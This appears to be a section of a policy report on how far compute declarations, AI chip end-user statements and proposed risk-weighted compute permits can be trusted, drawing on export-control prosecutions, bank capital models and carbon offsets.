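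Data centres already have these records, and developers must document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. More detailed rules may take a while. An internal Commission note from early 2026 gave energy reporting low priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

### Records from cloud companies

When a developer rents chips, the cloud company records which ones and for how long for billing. A customer who rents thousands of closely connected chips for several weeks is probably training a large model.

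In the example, the bill would show 8.64 million chip-hours. At 100% utilisation, the chips could have performed 3.1 × 10^25 operations, so the run could have crossed the threshold, but the bill can't prove that it did. A bill can be more useful for clearing a developer. If the customer had rented only 1,000 chips for 90 days, the run could not have reached the threshold, because even perfect utilisation would give only 7.8 × 10^24 operations. Cloud companies can narrow the range of possible totals further with data on traffic within and between the chips.

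Developers with their own data centres have no outside cloud supplier whose records a regulator could check. Google and Microsoft are cloud companies as well as AI developers, so their records wouldn't be independent evidence about their own models. If a developer rents from several companies, the regulator needs records from all of them. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would often need help from another government.

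The records exist in 2026, but none of the five instruments compared at the start requires cloud companies to report them. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for data to support their declarations. If honest developers near the threshold did this routinely, a developer that refused would start to look suspicious, in line with the economic argument about silence.

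### Hardware attestation

A cloud company's records are only as reliable as the company. With hardware attestation, the evidence comes from the chip, which signs a message using a secret key stored in the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

Nvidia's H100 can already attest to its identity and to the low-level software that controls it. This can confirm that a developer used a particular, genuine chip, but not how many training operations the chip performed. To support a compute declaration, the chip would also have to keep a secure record of its activity. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit that combines such records with regular inspections and monitoring of the chip supply chain.

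A complete system of this kind could settle the dispute over 30% or 40%, because inspectors could see how much work the chips had done. It could also expose undeclared runs, since the records would contain activity that matched no declaration. But it would miss any chip outside the system, so it would also need reliable information about who has the chips.

Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the necessary technology was not yet available. They also thought that using it comprehensively would require governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world to work together. That would take years, so regulators almost certainly can't rely on such a system in 2026.

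### Cryptographic proof of training

A proof of training would show that the model resulted from a particular sequence of training steps. In the simplest version, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and gives the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. If anyone later altered a copy, it would no longer match its fingerprint. An inspector chooses some intervals at random, repeats the training for each, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy.

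If the developer divides the run into 1,000 intervals and the inspector repeats 20, the inspector uses 2% of the original compute. If the developer's account is false for 5% of the intervals, the inspector has a 64% chance of repeating at least one of those intervals. If it is false for 20%, the chance is almost 99%. Chips can round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector has to allow for small discrepancies.

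Developers may not want an inspector to see their models and training data. A zero-knowledge proof lets the inspector confirm that a calculation is correct without seeing the confidential information used in it. Researchers have produced such proofs for the training of small neural networks. But producing the proof takes far more compute than the training, which makes the method impractical for a run of 10^25 operations. Repeating parts of a run is more realistic, though the Commission's counting rules don't include it.

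For a compute threshold, a proof also has to show that the developer did no more work than it declared, not just that it did at least that much. The proof would have to start from random parameters, because starting from an already trained model would leave out the compute used to train that model. The developer would have to prove separately how much compute it had used to generate synthetic data.

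### Runs that nobody declares

A regulator can't use a perfect proof for one model to detect another model that the developer never mentioned. To find undeclared training runs, it has to start with the people and places capable of carrying them out.

One option is to make cloud companies identify customers who rent a lot of compute. Another is to map large clusters of connected chips, using companies' announcements, chip sales and, in extreme cases, satellite images. A 2023 US executive order called for basic versions of customer checks and cluster reports, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The reports would have covered clusters with a combined peak speed above 10^20 operations a second. The 4,000 chips in the example reach only 4% of that, so even a complete map of such clusters wouldn't have included them. At 5.6 megawatts, they also use too little power to stand out among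 modern data centres.

Employees may therefore be the best witnesses to an undeclared run of this size. EU whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, including employees of developers and cloud companies. Outsiders may also become suspicious when a supposedly small model performs surprisingly well, but only if the company releases it.

### Why the temptation lies near the threshold

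Neither Erben and colleagues nor Casper and colleagues describe a proven case of a developer under-reporting its training compute to a regulator. The closest case is DeepSeek's cost figure, but that was a published statement about money. The lack of proven cases is weak evidence of honesty, because the Commission could not fine AI developers under these rules until August 2026 and a false figure like the one in the example would be hard to detect.

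The largest developers have little to gain from understating utilisation. Suppose one of them trains a model on 100,000 chips, as many as xAI's Memphis cluster had when it opened in 2024. At 40% utilisation, the chips would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in less than three days. After 90 days, they would have performed 3.1 × 10^26 operations, 31 times the threshold. To bring the declared total below the threshold by changing only this percentage, the developer would have to claim an implausibly low utilisation of about 1.3%.

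OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the EU's code of practice, which has a safety chapter for developers of models with systemic risk, so they can hardly claim that the rules don't apply to them. A large developer might still want to keep one of its smaller models below the threshold, but it would gain less from doing so than a newcomer would, because it already has staff and procedures for meeting the extra duties.

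A smaller company just above the threshold could avoid the cost of model evaluations, incident reporting and stronger security by changing one number to another plausible value. Many companies could afford a training run of this size, which Erben and colleagues estimate at roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations. The maximum fine is large by comparison, at €15 million or more. But if the company thinks it has a 5% chance of paying €15 million, the expected fine is €0.75 million, which may well be less than the cost of complying.

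Raising the threshold would move this temptation to other companies. The Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis. At 10^26, the figure California and New York already use, a company would need about 32,000 chips to reach the threshold in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Developers of that size would have the most to gain from a low estimate, and the 4,000-chip developer would have no reason to lie. If a government instead required a permit for every unit of compute, even the largest developers would save money by under-reporting.

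## How reliable are declarations about who receives and uses AI chips?

A training run large enough to reach a compute threshold needs thousands of advanced chips, and American export law restricts who may have them. The people who make declarations about these chips are mostly sellers, brokers and buyers. A buyer who signs the right statement can get scarce and valuable chips that the law would otherwise deny them. The prosecutions described below show what can happen to compute attestations under that incentive, because prosecutors have since compared some of these statements with where the chips went. No leading American AI developer is a defendant, so the cases can't show whether OpenAI or Google describes its models honestly.

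### From the order to the inspection

Suppose a company in Malaysia orders 100 AI servers, which often hold eight chips each, from an American manufacturer. The buyer supplies an end-user statement, which names the company that will use the servers and the place it will keep them. The manufacturer then runs a KYC check, which may cover who owns the buyer, whether the buyer has a data centre with enough power for 100 servers, and whether the order makes sense for a company of that size.

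If the sale needs a licence, the manufacturer applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, and certifies the facts in its application. Whoever ships the servers declares their contents and destination on the shipping papers. After delivery, the manufacturer or BIS can send an inspector to check whether the servers are where the buyer said they would be.

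Most of this paperwork repeats what the buyer first said, and only the inspector looks at the servers. If the end-user statement is false and the KYC check misses it, an honest manufacturer will copy the false claim into the licence application, and an honest shipping company will copy it onto the customs form.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. BIS confirmed this on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). Exporters therefore can't rely on the recipient's location alone, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* pointed out. They also have to find out who owns the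 buyer, and a buyer can hide its owner behind a shell company.

### Who vouches for what under the H200 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, makes it unusually easy to see whose word each condition depends on. It covers Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips. The bureau used to presume that it would refuse a licence to sell these chips to China, but it now considers each application individually if the exporter supplies a set of certifications.

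| Condition | Whose word it depends on | Independent test before export |
|---|---|---|
| American customers won't wait longer because of the sale | The exporter, with supporting data | None |
| China receives at most half as much computing power, in chips of the same type, as American customers have received | The exporter, with sales figures | None |
| No military or weapons use, and no barred party gets the chips or remote access to them | The exporter | None |
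| The buyer screens its own customers | The Chinese buyer, whose description the exporter passes on | None |
| A list of remote users from China, Russia and six other countries | The Chinese buyer, or another party to the sale that knows them | None |
| The buyer won't pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission | The Chinese buyer, if it rents out computing power | None |
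| The chips are no more powerful than the application states | The exporter | An American laboratory tests samples from each shipment |

BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It should be able to check the sales figures fairly well, because Nvidia's American customers have their own records of what they bought. Those figures limit exports to China. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could export at most 300,000 there.

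The laboratory must be independent of everyone involved in the sale and may earn only its testing fee from it. It chooses the samples itself. The exporter names the laboratory, an arrangement that showed weaknesses in Gujarat, but BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason. The test is therefore reasonably hard to game, but it measures only what the chip can do, so it can't show whether a hospital or an army will use an H200.

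For remote use, BIS depends largely on the buyer. Suppose a Chinese data centre gives the exporter a list of ten companies that will rent its chips, and one of them quietly resells its capacity to a military institute. The exporter has never dealt with that company, and the laboratory finished its work before the chips left the United States. The data centre is best placed to notice, but it would lose a customer if it acted on what it found.

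The screening requirement can also become an empty procedure of the kind Meyer and Rowan described. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) requires that the purchaser "has adopted export compliance procedures, including customer screening". A data centre can adopt a procedure, describe it accurately and never turn anyone away. BIS would learn more by asking how many customers the data centre had refused in the past year, and why.

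### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers that allegedly passed through several of these checks. On 19 March 2026, a court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds AI servers with Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

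The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The defendants and those executives prepared false documents naming that company as the end user so Super Micro would approve the orders. After delivery, a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. None of those involved had a licence.

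The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Neither figure is an estimate of the total diverted.

When Super Micro's compliance team came to inspect the servers in August 2025, the defendants had allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working dummy servers. The team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto dummies and their boxes. Sun then made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to the indictment.

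Both inspections seem to have relied heavily on labels. Since the dummies didn't work, an inspector could have exposed the scheme by switching one on. Even if only a tenth of the servers in a warehouse were dummies, an inspector who switched on 20 at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. A signature from the chip would also be harder to transfer to a dummy than a sticker is. The defendants also had time to prepare for the December visit, as Volkswagen did for its emissions tests.

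The case has reached a different stage for each defendant:

- **Sun** has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.
- **Liaw** pleaded not guilty and was free on a $5 million bond, with a trial set for 2 November, when Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* appeared. EconoTimes later gave 3 May 2027 as his next court date.
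- **Chang** lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

Sun's plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang did. The final customer is also disputed. Tom's Hardware reported that a Thai company received the servers and passed them to Alibaba, which denied receiving them.

Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro. The company told AP that the alleged conduct broke its policies and got around its compliance controls, and that it was cooperating with the investigation. In August 2026, after an independent review, it announced that its current senior management had not known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. That statement doesn't cover Liaw, who belonged to senior management when the servers were sold and has since left.

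If the indictment is right, some of the compliance team's own colleagues gave it false papers. A KYC check is designed to protect a seller from a dishonest customer, and it works much less well when one of the seller's own senior vice presidents is helping the customer pass. Government inspectors may also have trusted the papers more because an established American manufacturer had already accepted them.

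### Other prosecutions

Prosecutors have brought several smaller cases. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) and Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* describe the first convictions for diverting AI chips. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* and Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describe two more recent cases.

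| Defendants | Declared end user, goods or destination | Alleged real destination | Value | How it came to light | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global, Texas | "Computer servers" sent to Singapore | China and Hong Kong | $160.8 million bought or ordered | Agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta in February 2025 | Pleaded guilty; sentencing was set for February 2026 |
| Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, New York and Virginia | Goods made by "SANDKYAN", an invented company | China | Over $30 million seized | An undercover agent watched workers change the labels | Arrested and charged in late 2025 |
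| Tampa case | Janford Realtor, a property company with no completed deals | China | – | – | Charged |
| Los Angeles case | Malaysia or Singapore | China | – | – | Charged |
| Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English | – | China, through Thailand | Millions of dollars in chips sought | – | Charged |
| Owner of a Californian technology company | – | China | Over $300 million | – | Arrested by early October 2026 |

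Most of these remain allegations. EconoTimes compared five cases, including Super Micro's, and found guilty pleas and judgments among them, but also one ruling that excluded key evidence.

Some of the alleged lies should have been easy to catch. Hsu's company had been inactive for years when it began buying chips in October 2024, and it operated from a vacant office with a fake address. Janford had even less apparent need for AI chips. A seller who visited the office or asked for accounts would have had good reason to stop the sale. But sellers earn money if the sale goes ahead, so they are less disinterested than an employer reporting wages.

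The paperwork still helped investigators. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips had to stay in the United States unless he had a licence, which would have made it hard for him to claim he didn't know the rules. As with the defence contractors' scores, a precise statement gives prosecutors something they can disprove. The sanctions are also more personal than the fines in the AI safety statutes, which shareholders can bear. The most serious charge against the Super Micro defendants carries up to 20 years in prison.

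### The rule of November 2026

Malaysia and Singapore appear repeatedly in these cases. In the Los Angeles case, prosecutors said the declared destinations didn't require a licence at the time, so the papers looked valid when the goods left the United States. A smuggler who declared one of these countries and hid any Chinese owner could avoid a BIS review before the sale.

BIS has now closed much of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary had determined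 that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The rule also has a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

A licence requirement lets BIS ask questions before the chips leave, but the exporter and the buyer still supply the answers. The exemption for subsidiaries of American companies also gives Chinese buyers more reason to lie about who owns them, because a buyer that could pass as such a subsidiary would avoid the licence requirement.

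Chinese customers have also got around the controls without smuggling, by renting Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia, as Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) noted. This wasn't necessarily illegal or dishonest. BIS had previously advised that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre could therefore have truthfully declared where its chips were and who owned them while a Chinese company did all the training on them.

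The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and the other embargoed countries. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". For an AI chip, this is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers counts for about 16,000 units, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these would take about 386 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

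The limit applies to all such customers of a data centre combined, and BIS also counts data centres together if they are linked and share work. But a Chinese company that rented 700 chips from each of five unconnected data centres would apparently stay outside the rule if those data centres had no other such customers. It would struggle to train one large model this way, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. It could still train several smaller models or run existing ones.

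Suppliers might prefer not to know who a data centre's customers are, since the restriction depends on what they know. BIS has tried to prevent this. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of a data centre's KYC checks, including any Chinese ownership of its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve that warning sign before proceeding. This puts Milgrom's scepticism into practice, because a data centre can no longer benefit from saying nothing. It doesn't help against a data centre that provides a complete set of false records.

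An exemption for recommender systems may be more tempting to misuse. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, the licence requirement doesn't apply to computing power used exclusively to recommend products, services or content. The same chips can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day. The exemption comes with reporting requirements, but people outside the data centre would find it hard to check the reports using invoices or electricity bills.

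BIS has few inspectors abroad and can't easily prosecute a foreign company, but it can cut off its chip supply. A data centre that expects to buy new chips every few years has a lot to lose from that. Foreign governments can also supply information from outside the buyer's KYC file. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors could then compare the number of chips in customs records with the number working in the building.

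### How common is diversion?

The prosecutions show that some people falsify declarations about AI chips but, like the settlements with defence contractors, they don't show how common this is. The prosecuted cases may not even be typical of smuggling, since investigators are more likely to catch people who invent a brand name or work in front of cameras.

The number of cases also depends on how hard investigators look. The US began restricting these chips in October 2022, but the first conviction for diverting them came in November 2025. The lack of earlier convictions doesn't mean that no chips were smuggled, and the several cases since then don't prove that smuggling has increased.

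Some individual cases include estimates of how much was diverted. Prosecutors think about $50 million worth of Hsu's chips reached China, less than a third of what he bought or tried to buy. EconoTimes reports that an indictment in Taiwan alleges that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips reached China. Neither proportion can be applied to ordinary sales, because investigators had already singled these transactions out. Officials also suspect Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer based in Singapore, of diverting technology to China. Johnson reported that its deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Adding the $12 billion to the figures in the table would be a mistake, because the suspicion concerns only an unknown part of it.

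Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Even the lowest figure is two and a half times the 4,000 chips that could pass the EU's compute threshold in 90 days. But the estimate doesn't show how many declarations were false, because a single false end-user statement can cover thousands of chips.

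Nvidia disagrees that the system is failing. After the Super Micro indictment, it told AP that diversion was "a losing proposition across the board", that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and that enforcement is "rigorous and effective". Nvidia has an interest in this view because tighter rules could reduce its sales. But refusing support should reduce smugglers' profits, since buyers have reason to pay less for a server if they can't get repairs or official help.

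Other evidence supports Nvidia's position. Law enforcement stopped roughly $100 million of Hsu's planned exports and seized over $30 million of equipment in New Jersey. To get past inspections, the alleged conspirators in the Super Micro case had to obtain and relabel thousands of dummy servers, which took time and left video evidence. That effort suggests the inspections made the alleged scheme harder to carry out.

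Legal sales may also reduce the incentive to smuggle, because a Chinese company that can get a licence has less reason to pay a smuggler for the same chip. Hsu smuggled H100s and H200s. The Wire China noted that on the day prosecutors revealed his case in December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The January rule doesn't cover more powerful chips such as the B200 and B300, so it does nothing to reduce the profit from smuggling them.

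The Super Micro allegations are still hard to reconcile with Nvidia's claim that enforcement is effective. Prosecutors may be able to punish those responsible, but they haven't announced recovering the $510 million worth of servers. If the servers reached China in spring 2025, their new owners may have used them for two years by the time Liaw is next due in court.

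## Would tradable compute permits reward false safety claims?

False safety claims could become as valuable as false end-user statements if developers needed tradable permits for computing power, and needed fewer of them when their safety ratings were good. A market in compute permits or AI safety credits appears to exist only in proposals so far, but governments have tried comparable arrangements with bank loans, greenhouse gases, vehicle fuel and acid rain.

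### Two proposals

In February 2026, Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposed a cap on the total computing power that developers may use for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would decide which runs count as high-stakes, and developers would need permits for every unit of compute in them. Developers could trade the permits, as companies do in the EU's carbon market. A risk multiplier, set partly by independent evaluations, would let a developer with stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse use fewer permits for the same amount of compute. Random audits and escalating penalties would deter cheating.

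Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, mainly want AI companies to use less electricity and smaller companies to profit from being efficient. Their scheme covers only inference, the computing that a finished model does when it answers users, because they fear that a cap on training would harm research. Each year a governing body would give every large company free allowances according to the formula

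A = O × B × C

O is the company's output, measured in computations. B is a benchmark for how much power each computation should need. C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the governing body can raise or lower. If a company performs 1,000 units of computation and the benchmark is one allowance per unit, it receives 1,000 allowances. If it is efficient and uses only 800, it can sell the other 200.

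A false safety claim would earn nothing under this scheme unless the governing body tied the assistance factor to safety. But companies would have a reason to exaggerate their output. If the company in the example declared 1,100 units, it would receive 1,100 allowances and could sell 300, while its electricity bill stayed the same. Bornstein and Bedi don't explain how anyone would verify the declared output.

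They do prove that companies would perform fewer computations under the scheme than without a cap. In their model, each extra computation improves performance by less than the last, and a company stops when another one isn't worth its cost. Its best number of computations is (k/a)^(1/(k+1)), where a is the cost of one computation and k describes how quickly performance improves. Under the scheme, each computation also uses up allowances that the company could have sold for b, so the cost rises to a + b. With k = 1 and a and b both 0.01, the best number falls from 10 to about 7.

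The proof treats a company's allowances as fixed, although the formula makes them grow with its output. If this year's output determined this year's allowances, the efficient company in the example would gain spare allowances with every extra computation, and its best number of computations would rise to about 11.5. Basing the allocation on an average of past years would delay this effect and probably weaken it.

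### What a better rating would be worth

Christoph doesn't propose any values for the multiplier, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a developer plans a run of 100 units of compute. It needs 100 permits at a multiplier of 1.0 and 70 at a multiplier of 0.7. If a permit costs $1 million, the better rating is worth $30 million.

A developer that has to buy its permits saves this money whether or not it could resell them. Trading adds an incentive for a developer that already holds 100 permits and plans no other run. The better rating would leave it with 30 spare permits, which it could sell for $30 million if there were a market but could not otherwise use.

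Somebody else can use those 30 permits to train a model. If the seller's rating was too generous, its model is more dangerous than the regulator believes, and an innocent buyer adds compute that the regulator didn't mean to allow. This extra compute could add up across the market. A cap of 1,000 permits allows 1,000 units of compute if every developer has a multiplier of 1.0, but about 1,430 if they all have 0.7. The scheme is meant to allow that increase when the ratings are right, but if they are inflated, the cap fails even though every developer holds the permits it needs.

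### Banks that rated their own loans

Christoph acknowledges that capital rules for banks involve similar problems of measurement and gaming. Banks must finance part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so they can absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so banks generally prefer to hold less of it. Under the older rules, a bank usually needed the same amount of capital for any corporate loan of a given size. From 2007, the international rules known as Basel II let banks use their own models to estimate how likely a borrower was to default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed.

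In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) examined Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the new approach. These banks moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, so for a few years one bank's estimate for a company could affect that bank's capital requirement while another bank's estimate for the same company did not. Estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't, for the same company in the same year. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new approach, an increase of 76%.

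Banks charged similar or higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were no safer. They also underestimated defaults most when they had the most to gain, for example when they were short of capital. The underestimation was worse for loans made after the reform. A bank's estimate of a company's default risk didn't change significantly when the bank moved an existing loan to the new approach, so banks don't seem to have simply lowered existing figures. Behn and colleagues say their findings are not about outright fraud. An AI developer could similarly improve its rating by favouring the tests that its safeguards pass most easily, without anyone falsifying a result.

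The bias occurred even though German supervisors had approved each model and banks had to have used it internally for at least three years. The bias was weaker for the few borrowers that also had a rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare that rating with the bank's own.

In the United States, Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the risk that fifteen banks reported on large loans they had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans. Across a loan portfolio, the gap in the estimated probability of default could reach one percentage point. This occurred mainly in loans to privately held companies, about which outsiders know less. Banks faced no set penalty for a model that performed poorly.

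Some of the disagreement was probably honest. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large American banks often gave the same loan very different risk estimates, but only a few were systematically high or low. A regulator would find it hard to prove bias in a single rating when unbiased experts disagree so much.

### Carbon offsets had outside auditors

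Carbon offsets are a better test of the independent evaluations Christoph wants, because the banks rated their own loans. An offset is a credit for a tonne of greenhouse gas that a project claims to have kept out of the atmosphere, and the buyer typically uses it to compensate for its own emissions. The project's developer subtracts the project's emissions from a baseline, which is an estimate of emissions without the project. An outside auditor has to approve the result before the developer receives any credits.

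In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects and estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real emission reductions. Their analysis covered 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued at the time, and 812 million of these probably did not represent real reductions.

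| Type of project | Share of credits that were real | A main reason for the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | No detectable reduction | Wind farms with credits appeared no less viable than those built without them |
| Improved forest management in the United States | No detectable reduction | Land that owners were already harvesting less than average entered the scheme |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers made generous assumptions about how people used the stoves |
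| Destruction of SF6, an industrial gas | 16% | Plants generated more gas once they could earn credits |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Developers predicted too much deforestation without the project |
| Destruction of HFC-23, another industrial gas | 68% | Plants generated more gas, though the increase was smaller |

A project with a low percentage may still have protected some forest. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 projects and found that 36 had probably slowed deforestation. But together the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as independent estimates justified. Developers had often compared their forests with land that was easier to reach and therefore more exposed to clearing. In one Peruvian project, the forest took an average of 25.5 hours to reach,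 while the comparison area took 13.8.

Auditors could approve such claims because the rules left developers free to choose favourable data and methods. Swinfield and colleagues consider it critical, but not enough, that assessors have no conflict of interest. They also want developers to receive credits only after the event, based on a credible comparison.

AI evaluators would face a similar difficulty. To decide whether a developer deserves 0.7 or 0.9, they would have to estimate how much harm its model might do despite the safeguards. That estimate depends on how skilled an attacker they imagine and which failures they consider. If the developer can influence those choices, an independent evaluator may honestly give too favorable a rating.

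Among the cookstove projects, the method that measured stove or fuel use directly with meters had the lowest risk of over-crediting. Most project developers instead relied on occasional surveys or laboratory tests to estimate how much fuel households saved.

### Creating a problem in order to solve it

The two industrial gases in the table are waste products that warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Destroying one tonne of either therefore earns thousands of credits, as the researcher Lambert Schneider explained in Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Factories could destroy HFC-23 for less than €1 per credit while credits sold for up to €24, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

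Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied four Russian plants that earned credits under a United Nations scheme called Joint Implementation. Yeo (2015) reported in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that all four began generating more waste gas after they joined. At one plant, the SF6 generation rate rose from 2% to 16.9%. Russia approved the projects and issued the credits itself, with little outside oversight. Kollmuss said the researchers couldn't prove fraud and could only point to the facts, including the timing, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*.

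Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* had found the same pattern in developing countries, where plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for destroying it. The overall damage is less certain, because Carbon Pulse described another study which found that too many credits for some of these plants and too few for others may have cancelled out.

If regulators rewarded AI developers for reducing a model's risk, a developer could earn more by starting with a more dangerous model. It might leave out cheap protections until the first evaluation had set the baseline, then add them and collect the reward. Christoph's multiplier avoids this if evaluators judge only the remaining risk, not how much the developer has reduced it.

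### Fuel credits and sulphur dioxide

People can sell false credits even for something as easy to measure as a gallon of fuel. American refiners must obtain credits showing that somebody has produced renewable fuel, and producers generate these credits by reporting their output to a government system. Rodney Hailey, who ran a company in Maryland, sold about $9 million of credits for biodiesel he never made. In 2013 a federal court sentenced him to more than twelve years in prison.

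Refiners that had bought his credits in good faith had to replace them. A similar rule for compute permits would make the buyer of the 30 spare permits check the seller's safety rating. The buyer would be another sceptical reader of that rating, but would probably know less about the seller's model than the evaluator did.

The American market in sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, worked much better. From 1995, power plants in the programme needed one allowance for every ton they emitted. Coal-fired plants had to measure their emissions continuously with instruments in their chimneys and send the readings to the Environmental Protection Agency. This was still self-reporting, but operators had to test the instruments regularly. If an instrument stopped working for a long time, they had to replace the missing readings with deliberately high ones, so a broken monitor could cost the plant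 money.

An operator without enough allowances owed $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation, many times the price of an allowance in the early years. Nearly all plants complied, and power plants' emissions fell by about two thirds between 1990 and 2010. Cheaper low-sulphur coal and other regulations caused some of the decline, but the market did have a reliable count of the emissions being traded.

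### The metered part and the rated part

A risk-weighted compute permit would combine both kinds of market. A regulator can measure compute while the developer is using it, as with sulphur dioxide emissions, but someone has to estimate the risk multiplier, as with an offset, because nobody can observe the danger directly.

Christoph argues for regulating compute because judgements about a model's capabilities are subjective, and he compares compute to carbon measured at a smokestack. But his multiplier reintroduces that subjective judgement and puts a price on it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as relatively easy to measure but only a very imperfect proxy for risk, which is a good reason to want some adjustment. But nobody has agreed how to measure the danger. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*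 (2026), this is true even of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Compute use would also need to be metered, because developers could understate it. Declaring 30% utilisation instead of 40%, as in the earlier example, would make a run of 100 units appear to be 75. At $1 million per permit, the developer would save $25 million, almost as much as it could gain from the false safety rating. A regulator could remove this incentive by requiring permits for chip-hours, adjusted for each chip's peak speed, since utilisation would no longer affect the total. Developers with their own data centres would still need meters they couldn't tamper with.

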